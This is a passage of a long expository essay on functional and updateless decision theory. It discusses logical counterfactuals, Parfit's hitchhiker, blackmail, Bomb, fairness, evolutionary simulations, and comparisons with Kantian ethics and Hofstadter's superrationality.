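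The proof-based UDT of Soares and Fallenstein has a similar protection when the agent evaluates her own algorithm. If she could prove that she would not adopt some policy, she could also prove that it leads to the best outcome, since anything follows from a false supposition. She would then adopt it, contradicting the proof, so no such proof exists as long as arithmetic is consistent. The protection fails when she evaluates another algorithm, such as one that always returns "low". She can prove that it never returns "medium", and may therefore conclude that "medium" would be its best choice. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether it makes sense to ask what such a program would achieve by choosing differently, and whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it is an agent.

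Their version has other limits. It requires a device that can always tell whether a proof exists, which no computer can do. It also fails where outcomes are uncertain, because then there may be nothing to prove. It can even lose to a less capable opponent. In a game by Vladimir Slepnev, a person and a UDT agent each write down a number from 0 to 10 and receive that many dollars. If the numbers add up to more than 10, both get nothing. The person writes 9 because she reasons that the agent will foresee her choice and adapt to it. The agent does foresee it and writes 1, so she gets $9 and the agent gets $1.

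### Four ways to change a logical fact

Hebbar returns to graphs and asks how an agent should use one once she has it. The main example is Parfit's hitchhiker, whom the driver rescues only if she predicts that he will pay. In Hebbar's version, the rescue is worth 1,000 to the hitchhiker and paying costs him 1.

In an ordinary causal graph, everything downstream of an act lies in the future, so the agent can't have observed it yet. A logical graph is different. Whether the hitchhiker reaches town depends on whether his algorithm pays, so "I am in town" is downstream of his decision, and yet he can already see that it is true. Hebbar concludes that there are two choices to make about the *do* operator. The first is whether to cut the arrows that lead *into* the decision, so that changing it reveals nothing about what produced it. The second is whether the agent should forget what she has observed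 downstream. Together they give four versions:

| | Keep downstream observations | Forget downstream observations |
|---|---|---|
| **Cut incoming arrows** | Option 1: refuses | Option 2: pays |
| **Leave incoming arrows** | Option 3: refuses | Option 4: pays |

Under option 1 and option 3, which is EDT, the hitchhiker knows that he is safely in town whatever he does, so paying only costs him 1. (He might still pay because of an earlier commitment, which Hebbar treats separately.) Under options 2 and 4, he sets aside his knowledge that he is in town and works out from his decision whether he gets there. He gets 999 if his algorithm outputs "pay" and nothing if it outputs "refuse", so he pays.

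Options 2 and 4 recommend different actions in a logical version of XOR blackmail. Early in her life, an agent finds a proof that exactly one of two things will happen: she will die soon, or she will burn $10. Burning the money has no logical influence on whether she dies. Under option 4 she burns it anyway, because doing so is evidence that she won't die soon. Under option 2 she keeps it, because she has cut the arrows that represented this evidential link. Hebbar is unsure which option is better, and doubts that an agent who never updated on observations could ever be in this position.

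All four versions require a graph, so Hebbar asks what it would mean for one logical fact to cause another. "My algorithm takes one box" seems to cause "the predictor fills the box", and not the other way round. Hebbar hopes to define this through *conditional independence*, which statisticians also use to help infer ordinary causes. In the two-calculator example, once the agent knows the sum, it learns nothing more about one screen by looking at the other, as we would expect if both screens depend on the sum and neither depends on the other.

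The first of three candidate definitions uses the agent's own probabilities for logical facts. She checks which facts are informative about which others and draws arrows between them to match. This fails for facts she already knows, since nothing can be informative about them, so she also needs a way to forget a fact or return to the beliefs she held before she knew it. Hebbar has no general method for this.

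The second definition supplies one by using a logical inductor. The inductor's probabilities change as it computes, so the agent can look up the ones from an earlier step, when the fact was still uncertain.

The third definition, which doesn't require her to forget anything, relies on *Kolmogorov complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Two strings X and Y have something in common if K(X) + K(Y) is greater than K(X, Y), meaning that they are shorter to describe together than separately. Hebbar applies this idea to proofs and to the less rigorous arguments that usually convince people. Two facts are related if the shortest arguments for them share some structure. This fits the intuition about opponents who act alike for different reasons, since the shortest explanation of why one cooperates would have little in common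 with the explanation for the other. But a commenter pointed out that proving two facts together is never harder than proving them separately. The measure can therefore show that one fact is evidence for another, but not that it is evidence against it, as in the case of an opponent who does the opposite of what the agent does.

An agent who lets one choice stand for many instances must also avoid counting them twice. In the *Sleeping Beauty* problem, researchers toss a fair coin and wake a woman once if it lands heads or twice if it lands tails, and each time she has no memory of any other waking. On one popular view, she should think tails twice as likely as heads when she wakes, because tails produces twice as many wakings. If she can bet on tails at each waking, and also reasons that her decision settles both bets in the tails case, she counts the second waking twice and accepts odds of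 four to one, when two to one would be fair. Hebbar's remedy is for her never to update on observations, as in UDT, though Hebbar considers this an unfortunate drawback.

In the resulting method, the agent first guesses intuitively which logical facts cause which. She then checks her guess against the rules of conditional independence, revises it until it fits, and applies the *do* operator. Hebbar says that a proper formal theory would eliminate the first step. The check may not remove the need for a guess, because different graphs can fit the same pattern of dependence, although Hebbar expects that a rich enough set of facts would usually rule out the wrong ones. For now, an agent who faces someone only partly like her has to start by guessing which of the other person's thoughts depend on the same reasoning as her own, and her estimate of r can be no better than that guess.

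## Is it rational to keep to a policy that only costs in the world at hand?

Even when an agent knows exactly which systems depend on the output of her decision function, FDT and UDT can lead her to an act that, at that point, only makes her poorer. She hands over $100 after seeing the coin land heads, or sees the million and leaves the $1,000 beside it. What she gains from being someone who acts this way has either reached her already or belongs to a world she knows is not actual. Most critics of FDT accept that being such a person can be beneficial, but deny that the act itself is rational when the time comes.

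### Parfit's hitchhiker

The policy looks most reasonable in a case by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A hitchhiker is dying in the desert, and being left there would be as bad for him as losing $1,000,000. A driver will take him to the city if he promises to withdraw $1,000 on arrival and give it to her. She can't make him keep the promise, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether he is lying.

As Yudkowsky and Soares describe it, a CDT agent who reaches the city sees nothing further to gain by paying. A follower of EDT keeps the money too, since it would be bad news to learn that he was $1,000 poorer. Both can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them there. Before she decides, the two policies have these expected values:

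- Pay on arrival: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990
- Refuse on arrival: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

An FDT agent still compares these two figures at the cash machine, so he pays. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, considers a less perceptive driver, who is right only 70% of the time. Paying is then worth −$300,700 and refusing −$700,000. With these stakes, paying is the better policy as long as the driver is right more than about 50.03% of the time.

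Many people who would pay the driver would still take both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem, which has the same structure. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this may be because death in the desert is vivid in the hitchhiker's story, while the money left on the table is vivid in the Newcomb problem. A hitchhiker who keeps his $1,000 also betrays someone who saved his life. The feeling that he should pay may therefore be partly moral, which makes it weaker evidence about what is rational.

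Yudkowsky and Soares rely more on an argument from commitment. If the hitchhiker could sign a binding contract in the desert, followers of all three theories would tell him to sign. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to act predictably as if one were bound. Contracts take foresight and often cost money, and an FDT agent gets the same benefit without one. They add that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, because she would get more of what she wanted, and that it would be odd if parents had to hide the correct theory of rationality from their children.

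Critics reject the step from binding oneself to acting as if bound. Signing the contract gets the hitchhiker a ride, but paying at the cash machine gets him nothing he doesn't already have.

### Blackmail

In the next case, keeping to the policy means refusing to pay. A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and the agent $1,000,000 if it came out. She has written a program that, once started, will publish the information unless the agent pays $1,000 within 24 hours. Nothing else can stop it. Since publication would ruin her too, she starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. The agent then receives a letter explaining the situation.

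CDT and EDT agents pay, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, so blackmailing them is safe. An FDT agent refuses, because if her function returned "refuse", the blackmailer would probably not have started the program. The agent therefore seldom gets a blackmail letter.

Suppose that the blackmailer sometimes wrongly expects a refuser to pay, and let e be the probability of this mistake. The expected losses are:

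- Pay: $1,000
- Refuse: e × $1,000,000

Refusing is better when e is below 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares give an error rate of 0.09% as an example, at which a refuser loses $900 on average. They say that an FDT agent would pay if the rate were 0.011%. This must be a misprint, since a refuser would then lose only $110 on average. They probably meant 0.11%, which gives an average loss of $1,100.

At an error rate of 0.09%, an FDT agent may still receive the blackmailer's letter. She refuses to pay, even though she knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her and that refusing will now cost her a million dollars. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz makes this harder to accept by lowering the price. His agent can escape ruin by paying $1, once, to a very reliable blackmailer, and she will never be in a similar situation again. Schwarz calls it insane to refuse. He considers it irrelevant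 that she probably wouldn't have received the threat if she were a refuser, because "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

One commenter objected that an FDT agent *would* pay a small enough demand if the blackmailer were fallible. The formula above implies that if ruin costs $1,000,000 and the demand is $1, she pays when the blackmailer's error rate is above one in a million. Schwarz replied that his example needs only a blackmailer with a lower error rate.

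Other defenders of FDT say that the person reading the letter may be only a hypothetical version of the agent in the blackmailer's thoughts, and that by refusing she makes this likely. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical.

Another example under his post has much smaller stakes. Alice pays Fred $20 for walking her dog and a few days later asks for $9 back. She convinces him that before she paid, she had worked out what FDT would lead him to do if she asked. She would have paid him only $10 if FDT would have led him to keep the money. If Fred follows FDT, he returns the $9, because that leaves him with $11 instead of $10. This example has no desert or fortune to influence the reader, and it is much less obvious that Fred should pay.

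### Bomb

The best-known case against FDT comes from MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box holds a live bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of the agent and put the bomb in the left box if and only if the simulation took the right one. The predictor makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note predicting that the agent would take the right box. The agent is happy with her life, is the last person in the universe, and will never meet another predictor. An agent who follows CDT or EDT takes the right box and pays the $100, while one who follows FDT takes the left box and burns to death.

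To see why, suppose that the simulation also saw a bomb on the left. Let B be the sum of money that would be as bad for the agent to lose as burning to death. She compares two outputs for the input "there is a bomb on the left":

- **Left.** The predictor almost certainly foresaw this and left the bomb out, so the agent would find an empty left box and take it for nothing. With a probability of one in a trillion trillion, the bomb is there and she burns. Her expected loss is B divided by a trillion trillion.
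- **Right.** The predictor almost certainly foresaw this and put the bomb in, so the agent pays. Her expected loss is almost exactly $100.

Taking the left box is better if B, the dollar equivalent of how bad it is to burn to death, is less than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. An agent who thought burning to death was worse than that would take the right box. But hardly anyone acts as though death were that bad. People who cross a busy road to save $100 accept a far higher chance of a painful death than they would by taking the left box.

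This calculation would be sensible for someone who had not yet seen the boxes. It is shocking here because the agent uses the sight of the bomb to identify which output she is choosing, but not to update the probability that there is a bomb. She therefore multiplies B by one in a trillion trillion while looking at the bomb that will kill her. If she updated, she would compare a loss of B with a loss of $100.

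This verdict does not follow from the idea that she and the simulation share a function alone. An agent could accept that idea and still condition on what she sees, as the "updateful FDT" agent does in MacDermott and colleagues' comparison. She would then take the right box.

MacAskill turns the objection into a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent who is certain what situation she is in and what each act will bring should choose the act that brings the most utility. An FDT agent violates this principle, though it seems about as modest as a principle of rationality could be.

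Demski replied that the agent in Bomb was not always certain. The story includes an error rate, so it also describes the other ways things could have gone, and Demski thinks a strategy should be judged by how it does across all of them. Someone who takes the left box has trillion-trillion-to-one odds of doing better than someone who takes the right one. On this view, objecting that she burns in the remaining case is like criticizing a very good bet because it lost.

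But a gambler who learns that she has lost can no longer withdraw her bet, whereas the agent in Bomb can still choose which box to take. Demski's reply shows that taking the left box belongs to a good strategy, but not why the agent should follow that strategy in the one case where it kills her.

Another commenter pointed out that the answer depends on what the simulation saw. If it saw *no* bomb, the prediction depended on what the agent would do with an empty left box. Her response to a bomb then has no influence on the predictor, and a UDT agent who sees one takes the right box. If the simulation saw a bomb, the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation. Someone who cares only about herself, whichever of the two she is, should still take the right box, because if she is the simulation, she will soon end whichever box she takes. But a UDT agent's utility function covers whole histories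 of the world, with no marker for which person in them is "me", so she has to care about her copies as much as about herself. The commenter thought this a reasonable way to build an AI, but humans may well have the selfish kind of values, which UDT can't represent.

Bentham's Bulldog repeats the Bomb case in a 2026 essay against FDT and rejects any appeal to simulation, arguing that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious. The agent would then know that she isn't the simulation.

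The essay adds its own case. Everyone is asleep, and a predictor who is 99.9% accurate will wake you only if he expects you to cut off your own leg thirty years later for no benefit. You wake up. Thirty years later, if you follow FDT, you cut off your leg, provided that losing it is less than about 99.9% as bad as never waking would have been. Bentham's Bulldog finds this crazy, because the chance that you are awake is already 100%.

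Giving up the leg plays the same part here as paying the $1,000 does for the hitchhiker. In each case someone grants a great benefit because they expect a sacrifice, and the sacrifice is made only after the benefit is secure. The cases differ in that the driver wants the money, while nobody gains from the loss of the leg, and in that the hitchhiker made a promise. These differences may lead a person to pay the driver and keep her leg, but neither appears in the calculation that leads an FDT agent to pay.

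### Procreation

Schwarz constructed a case with no predictor in which followers of FDT seem to do worse than followers of CDT. An agent is deciding whether to have a child, which she is sure would make her life miserable. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT led people in this position to remain childless, she might well not exist, and she would rather exist miserably than not at all. So she has the child. A follower of CDT with the same father remains childless and has a good life.

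Suppose she values not existing at 0, a miserable life at 40 and a good life at 100, and let q be the probability that her father's choice came from the same function as hers. Having the child is then worth 40 and remaining childless is worth (1 − q) × 100, so she has the child if q is above 0.6.

As in Bomb, the agent sets aside something she knows, in this case that she exists. Schwarz also meant the case to challenge a common defence of FDT, that it is good to be disposed to act as it recommends. The agent's birth depended on her father's disposition, not her own. She makes herself miserable because she supposes that FDT leads to the same choice for both of them.

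Several readers thought the story was incoherent. If her father faced exactly the same choice, he had a child because of what his own father would have done, and so on back through the generations. The first person in the line had no such reason and would have remained childless. Schwarz replied that the agent only has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice, and needn't be certain. The reply seems to save the example, though an agent who thought about her great-grandparents might lower her estimate of q.

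Another reader said the comparison is unfair because the two agents aren't choosing between the same outcomes. A CDT agent who stays childless gets a good life, while an FDT agent who does so probably gets no life at all. An FDT agent would calculate the outcomes this way. Schwarz would answer that both agents already exist, and that either would have a good life if she had no child.

### More utility for whom?

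Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT is that its followers get more utility. Whether this is true depends on when one starts counting. The table gives the results for three of the cases, with a blackmailer who errs 0.09% of the time:

| | Keeps to the policy | Abandons it |
|---|---|---|
| **Hitchhiker, still in the desert** | −$10,990 | −$990,000 |
| **Hitchhiker, already in the city** | −$1,000 | $0 |
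| **Blackmail, before the prediction** | −$900 | −$1,000 |
| **Blackmail, letter in hand** | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000 |
| **Bomb, before the prediction** | almost $0 | almost −$100 |
| **Bomb, facing the boxes** | burns to death | −$100 |

FDT does better than CDT if we compare agents over their whole lives, including the situations they never get into, but someone who compares agents already in the same situation will prefer CDT.

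One of Schwarz's commenters defended the first kind of comparison by pointing out that an FDT agent rarely gets into the bad situations. Schwarz accepted that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average than selfish followers of CDT. But he thought a better test was to compare the theories' results over a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them, though he admitted that he couldn't prove it was better.

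MacAskill suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares are answering a different question from causal and evidential decision theorists. Checkmate determines who has won a game of chess, but a player who wants to win also needs rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. Moral philosophers similarly distinguish a *criterion of rightness*, which determines whether an act is right, from the method someone should use to decide. Causal and evidential decision theory (CDT and EDT) are criteria for judging acts. If Yudkowsky and Soares are recommending a method because people who use it do well, FDT is not a rival to CDT or EDT.

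If FDT is judged as a method for making decisions, it would also have to be compared with every other method, and which one is best depends on the world. MacAskill, for example, would not want a daughter to follow FDT in a country that burned FDT's followers at the stake. In ordinary life, people do better by following simple rules than by calculating expected utilities as any of these theories would.

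Demski offered a more exact standard, that FDT should give the output with the highest expected utility according to the decision problem's prior. MacAskill objected that this would make people ignore what they learn. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but then tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. Judged by your prior, avocado is still the better choice. Demski answered that we should compare policies, and that "choose whichever you turn out to like" does better by the prior than "always choose avocado". This is right about sandwiches, because your choice after tasting affects nothing in the worlds where you liked avocado. But in Bomb the choice does affect the other worlds, so the answer doesn't settle the disagreement there.

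Bentham's Bulldog argues that every theory wins by its own standard. CDT agents get the most utility caused by their acts. EDT agents do well if we compare average outcomes, since in the smoking lesion case they smoke less and are healthier than other people. The claim that FDT wins because it gets the most utility "downstream" of one's decision function assumes that this is the utility that counts. The argument for FDT also leaves out the possibility that a disposition can be good to have and still produce irrational acts.

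A CDT agent who foresees problems like these would rather stop following CDT. Demski points out that the same is true of EDT but not of FDT. Some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept this but hold that a correct theory can advise people to stop following it. The argument against CDT also applies only to future problems. An agent who still follows CDT when she gets the blackmailer's letter has no reason by her own standards to refuse.

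### Fair problems

Any decision theory does badly if someone sets out to punish the people who follow it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent who always chooses the option that comes first in the alphabet. She would do well if a predictor rewarded everyone who decided that way, but this would not make her rational. Two-boxers think Newcomb's problem likewise rewards irrational people.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Newcomb's predictor rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, however they reach that decision. They call a problem *fair* if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem. A predictor who scanned people's brains and fined the followers of CDT would be unfair, as would one who paid people today for what they would do in some other problem. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT in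 every fair problem, and they have not managed to construct a counterexample that seems fair to them.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit in a footnote that they can't yet define fairness precisely. Suppose someone has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. An FDT agent always loses this game, while CDT and EDT agents may win. The outcome depends only on what each player does, so the game looks fair by the informal definition. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is unfair to the FDT agent, and would prefer to compare her result with that of a CDT agent who has to act differently from a copy of a CDT agent. But they have no general way to convert a problem that is unfair to one theory into the corresponding problem for another.

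Schwarz finds a further ambiguity in the word "depends". A causal decision theorist can say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome depends not only on the agent's behaviour but also on the contents of the opaque box, which she can't control. An evidential decision theorist will read "depends" differently, and on that reading EDT will often do best. Schwarz allows that FDT may do best in many fair problems on some reading, but thinks that reading would be made to suit FDT.

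Demski believes that a precise version is possible for a limited class of problems, which game theorists call single-player extensive-form games. One can draw such a game as a tree whose branches are chance events and the player's choices. In such a tree, a player can't be punished for her reasoning, so unfair problems don't arise. UDT recommends the policy with the highest expected value at the root of the tree. Game theorists usually also require that the player's choices look best from every later point she might reach. Demski drops this requirement, but critics of FDT in effect insist on it. So even on fair problems, the parties disagree about whether to judge a choice from the root of the tree or from the branch where the agent makes it.

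### A simulated population

Topper hoped to compare the theories using evolutionary game theory, in which researchers simulate a large population whose members play a game against one another and the successful types multiply. Topper argued that if agents who pay drivers and resist blackmail spread through such a population, this would directly show the advantage that defenders of FDT have in mind.

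The simulation starts with about 10,000 agents, who meet in random pairs for about 100 rounds. After that, 1% of the population reproduces and 1% dies. Agents with high scores are more likely to reproduce, and agents with low scores are more likely to die. Another 0.1% switches to a random type. This cycle repeats over many generations.

One of Topper's three games is a prisoner's dilemma. Both players get 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other player gets 1. A third of the agents always cooperate, a third always defect, as CDT agents would, and a third follow FDT. Before each game, each player receives a signal about the other's type, which is right 90% of the time and otherwise indicates one of the other two types with equal probability.

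Followers of CDT ignore the signal, because defecting is better against everyone. An FDT agent who receives the signal for "FDT" is probably facing another agent with the same decision function, so she cooperates. She defects against everyone else, including those who always cooperate, because their choices don't depend on hers. The average scores for the first generation follow from these rules:

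| | Against defectors | Against cooperators | Against FDT agents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FDT agents** | 3.85 | 9.85 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| **Defectors** | 4 | 10 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| **Cooperators** | 1 | 7 | 1.3 | 3.1 |

FDT agents do slightly worse than defectors against the other two types, since they sometimes mistake an opponent for one of their own. They more than make up for this when they meet each other. Once the unconditional cooperators have died out, FDT agents still do better than defectors if they are more than about 6% of the population.

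Topper concludes that FDT performs well in classical games as well as in puzzles about predictors. This result depends on the signal, because FDT agents could not single out their own kind if agents could tell nothing about each other. Topper defends the assumption of a signal by noting that people are partly transparent. Poker players study each other's faces, and some biologists think that human intelligence evolved largely through competition between lying and detecting lies.

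A simulation of this kind can show which behaviour spreads under given conditions, but not that the behaviour is rational, and Schwarz had already conceded that FDT agents may do better on average. The simulation also doesn't show that the successful agents need FDT, because a simple creature that cooperated with anyone who gave the same signal as itself would score just as well without having the concept of a decision function.

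### Other ways to explain the policy

Schwarz thinks evolution could produce the same behaviour by changing what agents want. If a prisoner cares as much about her twin's sentence as about her own, CDT leads her to stay silent. If a blackmailer's victim is proud enough to prefer mutual ruin to submission, CDT leads him to refuse, and blackmailers will leave him alone. Schwarz would rather build a CDT agent who cares about other people than a selfish agent who follows FDT. A commenter complained that this blurs the line between goals and strategies, because one can justify almost any behaviour by adding a suitable desire. The proposal also doesn't help a hitchhiker who cares only about money and survival decide what to do.

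MacAskill prefers to keep CDT and apply it to dispositions as well as acts. On this view, which MacAskill calls *global* CDT, the right act and the right disposition are each the one with the best effects. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can then be the right act even though the right disposition is to cooperate, since other people may notice a person's disposition. A hitchhiker should be the sort of person who pays, but when he pays on reaching the city, he acts irrationally because of a disposition that it was rational to have.

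Global CDT explains why both sides seem to have a point, but it doesn't cover all the cases. A disposition can only have effects after someone acquires it. If a predictor made the forecast before the agent was born, the agent can't put the million in the box by changing her character.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that it can be rational to be disposed to keep agreements with people who are similarly disposed, and that acts which express a rational disposition are themselves rational. Schwarz considers FDT very similar to Gauthier's theory and to Justin Fisher's "disposition-based" decision theory. In his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, he criticised them for not discussing either theory.

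Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2009) comes even closer to an updateless theory. It starts with a case that has no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time, speeding up so that he gets through them all within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking any given piece makes her slightly better off, so she takes them all and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she would have nearly all of the apple and stay in Eden.

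Some philosophers had said such cases only show how useful it is to be able to bind oneself. Meacham rejects this defence of the standard theories. He argues that an agent who can bind herself has more options and so faces a different problem, and that following the theories is still disastrous for an agent who can't.

Meacham's alternative is to choose the act that one would have bound oneself to. The agent considers *comprehensive strategies*, which assign an act to every decision problem she might face, and evaluates each by her initial probabilities P₀ and utilities u₀. The value of a strategy S is Σ P₀(w if S) × u₀(w), summed over all possible worlds w, where the "if" can be causal or evidential. She then performs the act that the best strategy assigns to her present situation. Unlike Gauthier's theory, this one doesn't require her to have made a plan or commitment earlier, so it applies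 to someone who has never thought about blackmail until the letter arrives.

Meacham considers why anyone should act on probabilities she no longer holds, and answers that it is hard to state this worry without assuming the standard theory. If it is rational to follow the best initial strategy, an agent who does so is acting reasonably now. But Meacham admits that this rule has odd results. Suppose an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar, and her best strategy is to go there and not drink. Under the rule, she should go, even though she believes she will probably give in and drink. Following the first part of a plan can be a mistake when nothing makes her keep to the rest, even if she would have bound herself to the whole plan.

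One of Bentham's Bulldog's objections to FDT is that almost all academic decision theorists reject it. Meacham's paper shows that the underlying idea has had some academic support, and that philosophers can reach it without counterpossibles. A reader of Bentham's Bulldog's essay complained that a theory with such interesting ideas deserved better than the description "devoid of genuine content", though the reader agreed that Bomb is a difficult case and disliked talk of changing the past.

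A 2026 proposal tries to end the dispute by dividing the subject in two. Decision theory would deal with which choices are rational, and a separate "commitment theory" would deal with how people should bind their future selves to irrational ones. FDT would then describe what a single general commitment, made in advance, covers. On this reading, critics are right that taking the bomb is irrational, but the best commitment still includes taking it, as defenders claim.

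The proposal requires the reader to accept less than FDT does, since it doesn't claim that the agent controls the past. But it gives up what Yudkowsky and Soares most wanted to establish, that paying and refusing are rational at the moment of choice. The proposal gives no reason to take the left box to someone who has never made the commitment. Someone who has made it, and now sees the bomb, must decide whether to honour it, and her own future happiness gives her every reason not to. Here the proposal appeals to loyalty to one's past self, and to a kind of honour in keeping a commitment after bad luck.

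## Does choosing for every instance of one's procedure amount to a moral law?

Loyalty and honour are moral reasons that neither FDT nor UDT supplies. An FDT agent pays the driver because that output serves whatever goals she already has. Still, her way of choosing resembles a familiar kind of moral reasoning. She can't make an exception for herself, because every other instance of her procedure in the same situation will choose as she does. Several writers on these theories have compared this with Immanuel Kant's view that we should act only on principles that could be laws for everyone.

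### Promises that pay

Keeping promises can benefit a selfish agent whose procedure other people can predict, but that is different from her being morally obliged to keep them. In Parfit's hitchhiker, keeping a promise benefits the hitchhiker because the driver rescues only people who she predicts will keep theirs. But suppose she can't tell who is lying, and rescues anyone who promises her $1,000. Then whether the hitchhiker reaches the city doesn't depend on what his decision function returns once he is there. Paying costs him $1,000 and gains him nothing in any possible world, so a selfish FDT agent makes the promise and keeps the money. Anyone who thinks that promises create moral obligations will say that he owes this driver just as much as the one who can predict what he will do.

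Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT as a theory of *instrumental* rationality, which concerns how to get what one wants and doesn't address what one ought to want. An agent's decision function works the same way whether her goals are kind or cruel. In the traditional prisoner's dilemma, the players are suspected criminals. If they share a procedure and both stay silent, they do well for themselves, which may be bad for everyone else.

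To conclude that an FDT agent has a moral obligation, we need a further premise about what she should care about or what other people may demand of her. Gauthier hoped to do without one by deriving moral constraints from rational self-interest, though his argument also assumes that people can tell how others are disposed to act.

### Kant's universal law test

In its best-known wording, Kant's *categorical imperative* requires us to act only on a maxim that we can also will "should become a universal law" (*Groundwork*, 1785, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Categorical imperative*). A *maxim* is the principle behind an act, such as "when I need money, I will borrow it and falsely promise to repay it". The imperative is categorical because it applies to all rational beings, whatever they want. A *hypothetical* imperative applies only to people with a certain aim, such as "take one box"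 for people who want money. All of an FDT agent's conclusions are hypothetical in this sense.

Kant used the example of a borrower who falsely promises to repay a loan. If everyone who needed money made such promises, lenders would stop believing them, and nobody could get a loan that way. The borrower's maxim would defeat its own purpose if it became a law, so he can't consistently will it to become one.

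An FDT agent who is thinking of making a false promise also imagines other people doing the same, but only those whose choices depend on her decision function. Suppose that 1,000 people each borrow $1,000 from a lender who can't judge them individually. If more than 5% fail to repay, the lender will stop lending to all of them, and each borrower values future loans at $5,000. Ten of them are selfish FDT agents who share a procedure, and the rest always repay. If the ten keep the money, only 1% of the loans go unpaid and the lending continues. Each gains $1,000, so they don't repay. If 100 borrowers shared the procedure, their defaults would end the lending. Each would lose $5,000 to gain $1,000, so they would all repay.

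A Kantian condemns a false promise whether 10 people or 100 share the procedure. She asks what would happen if everyone acted on the maxim, no matter how few people are likely to do so. An FDT agent, by contrast, wants to know how many people's choices actually depend on the function she is computing.

Kant also uses a different test from FDT. He asks whether someone can will her maxim as a law, and he concluded that lying is wrong whatever the circumstances. An FDT agent compares expected utilities, so if she wants to save a life and can do it by lying, she lies, unless being someone who lies in such cases would lose her more utility in other situations.

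FDT agents can even exploit people who behave as a Kantian would like, as they exploited the unconditional cooperators in Topper's simulation. They could hardly will this as a universal law, because if everyone acted this way, there would be no unconditional cooperators left to exploit.

*Immanuel Kant and the Decision Theory App Store*, a half-joking forum essay, tries to get closer to Kant by deriving a kind of universal law from instrumental rationality. Suppose the best decision function defects against its twin. We can then construct a new function that cooperates with any player known to run it too, and otherwise does what the old one did. If we set aside worlds where someone punishes people for using a particular function, the new function does better against its own twin and no worse elsewhere, so the old one wasn't the best. The best function must therefore choose as if for all its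 instances in similar situations, whatever goals each of them has.

The essay then imagines companies competing to offer decision-making apps. Each app reads its user's beliefs and goals and tells her what to do. An app that advises both players in a prisoner's dilemma to cooperate will attract users from one that advises both to defect. In the end there is only one app, or several that coordinate as if they were one, and it in effect makes laws for all its users. It can't predictably sacrifice some users to benefit others, because those users would switch to a rival. The author compares this to Kant's rule to treat people as ends and never merely as means.

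One commenter pointed out that a user would do best to install the cooperative app and then ignore its advice. The app would therefore have to predict who will follow it, and people are bad at telling which decision theory a stranger uses. A second commenter thought the result was closer to utilitarianism than to Kantian ethics, since an app could still use someone as a mere means if others gained enough. The author agreed, and guessed that the ideal app would resemble both views without matching either.

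A third commenter found a more direct connection in the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's reading of Kant, on which the test of an act is whether it could be *everyone's* way of achieving its purpose. If two people follow the same algorithm and both know it, neither can fool the other with a lie, because each would expect the lie she would tell in the other's place. In this case Kant's reasoning matches the FDT agent's, though the essay's author wasn't sure how far the point generalises.

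Choosing for every instance of one's procedure doesn't seem to produce a law that covers everyone Kant had in mind. The essay counts people as rational only if they follow the best decision function, and its author advises against making laws for anyone else because they won't obey. Kant's rational beings include people who reason badly or act wrongly. They are still subject to the moral law, and others may not use them merely as means. The app's users have no such reason to spare someone who has never installed it.

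### Hofstadter's superrationality

In a 1983 column in *Scientific American*, Douglas Hofstadter proposed a way of reasoning he called *superrationality*. His central claim is that ideal thinkers who face the same situation will all reach the same answer, "so long as reasoning alone is the ultimate justification for their conclusion" (quoted in *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality On Symmetric Games*, 2017). Superrational players therefore consider only the outcomes in which they choose alike, so they cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, as twins who follow FDT do.

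Like FDT, Hofstadter's argument doesn't require either player to cause the other's choice or care about the other. But he assumed that all the players are ideally rational and know this about each other. An FDT agent cooperates if her opponent's choice is likely enough to depend on her decision function, whether or not the opponent is rational. She also doesn't assume that another person will choose as she does just because both are rational, since their procedures might differ.

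As *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) points out, Hofstadter's method also applies only to *symmetric* games, in which the players have the same options and could swap places without changing the payoffs. But FDT applies to Newcomb's problem, which isn't symmetric because the agent chooses boxes and the predictor fills them.

*Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020) contrasts superrationality with a proposal by the economist John Roemer. Roemer's "Kantian optimizer" also compares only the outcomes in which everyone acts alike, but she doesn't have to believe that the others will act as she does. She chooses the act that would be best for everyone if everyone chose it. In a prisoner's dilemma, she cooperates even with someone who is certain to defect, whereas an FDT agent defects.

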